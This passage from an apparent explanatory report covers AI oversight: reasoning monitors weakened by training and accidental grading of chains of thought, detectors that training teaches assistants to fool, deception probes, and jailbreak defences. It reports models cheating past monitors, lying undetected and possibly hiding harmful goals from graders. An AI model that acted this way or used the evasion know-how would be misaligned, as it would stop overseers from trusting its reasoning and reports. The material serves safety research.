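With the limit, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining cheats. Without the limit, the model cheated least but also solved far fewer problems.

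Training can put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. When Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to reason more briefly, an AI judge's average score for the completeness and readability of its reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. Their fix recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

It can also be accidental. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an error at OpenAI that let some of the models grading outputs during training also read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs in question. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and that a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant.

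Redwood Research mostly accepts this, and estimates that the evidence reduces the extra concern by 80%. But an average can hide the loss of something rare. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader penalized only those mentions, the penalty would apply to 15 runs in a million. The model might stop mentioning the goal while the general measure stayed the same. The training is so large that even this small share could exceed the amount used in most published experiments.

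Anthropic made a similar mistake when training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error went unnoticed for a long time. Preventing such mistakes may not be enough, because models also learn from earlier models' outputs, and training on final answers can affect the reasoning too.

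### Training against a detector

An anomaly detector is weakest against harm that looks like ordinary use, as T3's poor results on plainly worded harmful prompts showed. An attacker whose request already looks ordinary doesn't need to disguise it to get past the detector.

Training against the detector would make more of the harm look ordinary. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for the logarithm of each reply's probability under a model of normal conversations, where 95% of replies to booking requests confirmed the appointment and 5% reported a problem. Before training, when the calendar fails, the assistant reports the error 80% of the time and falsely confirms the appointment 20% of the time. If the detector reads only the reply and β is 1, the honest report has a weight of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the false confirmation has a weight of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. After training, the assistant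 therefore falsely confirms the appointment 0.19 / 0.23 = 83% of the time.

Most direct evidence comes from detectors trained on examples of deception, so it applies only indirectly to anomaly detectors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* set up a case much like the four strategies. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a flagged lie −1. Simulated raters used these values to choose between replies, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie to the truth only 12% of the time. Their choices trained a reward model, which then trained the assistant.

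With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of replies after training from a model with 1 billion parameters, and 14% from one with 405 billion. The improvement with size is encouraging, but the 1% miss rate before training was a poor estimate of how common undetected lies would be afterwards. Training may have favoured the lies that the detector missed, or the assistant's own lies may have differed from those in the detector's data. False alarms also rose to impractical levels when the detector's data came from a different source.

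The researchers used the detector only to label comparisons, never as a direct penalty during reinforcement learning. In earlier work they cite, models penalised using a deception probe learned to evade it, unless the penalty was weighted heavily enough or training kept the model close enough to its original behaviour. Prasad and colleagues' probes also remained effective through training, so evasion isn't inevitable.

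A probe can also stop working after training that doesn't target it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses deception probes that failed this way after reinforcement learning. It points out that when a question has only two answers, a probe may track the answer that the model's instructions call for instead of the true one. The probe will then score worse than chance on deceptive replies, even if the model's activations still contain the truth. A developer should therefore retest a probe after any substantial training, and refit it before concluding that the model has learned to hide something.

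### What a visible refusal reveals

Attackers can make repeated attempts to get past a filter that protects a public model. They learn from each visible refusal that the attempt failed, and from a series of refusals they learn roughly where the boundary lies. A silent filter would reveal less, but it would also mislead honest users and prevent them from reporting false alarms.

Anthropic chose to tell users whenever the weaker model answered instead of Fable 5. It acknowledged that false alarms would frustrate some users and said it aimed to reduce them after launch. A developer can tell users that a safeguard acted without disclosing its score or what triggered it. In the two-stage design by Cunningham and colleagues, a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a second check, so outsiders don't see a refusal for every flag.

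Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. Its stated goal is to make the rest slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone uses them at scale. Its internal tests give an automated attacker useful feedback by letting it continue for 400 turns and start again after a block. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

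Limiting the number of attempts can matter more than hiding the result of each. Suppose every attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An attacker who makes 400 attempts has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once, but only about a 0.2% chance if the developer suspends the account after 20. Feedback improves later attempts, which strengthens the case for acting early. These figures assume that the attacker can't open new accounts.

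Detecting a pattern across many attempts requires keeping records of them. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it logs all human access to the data, doesn't train models on it and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. Visible refusals help preserve trust by letting users know when a safeguard has acted, but storing their conversations gives them some reason to trust the company less with their privacy.
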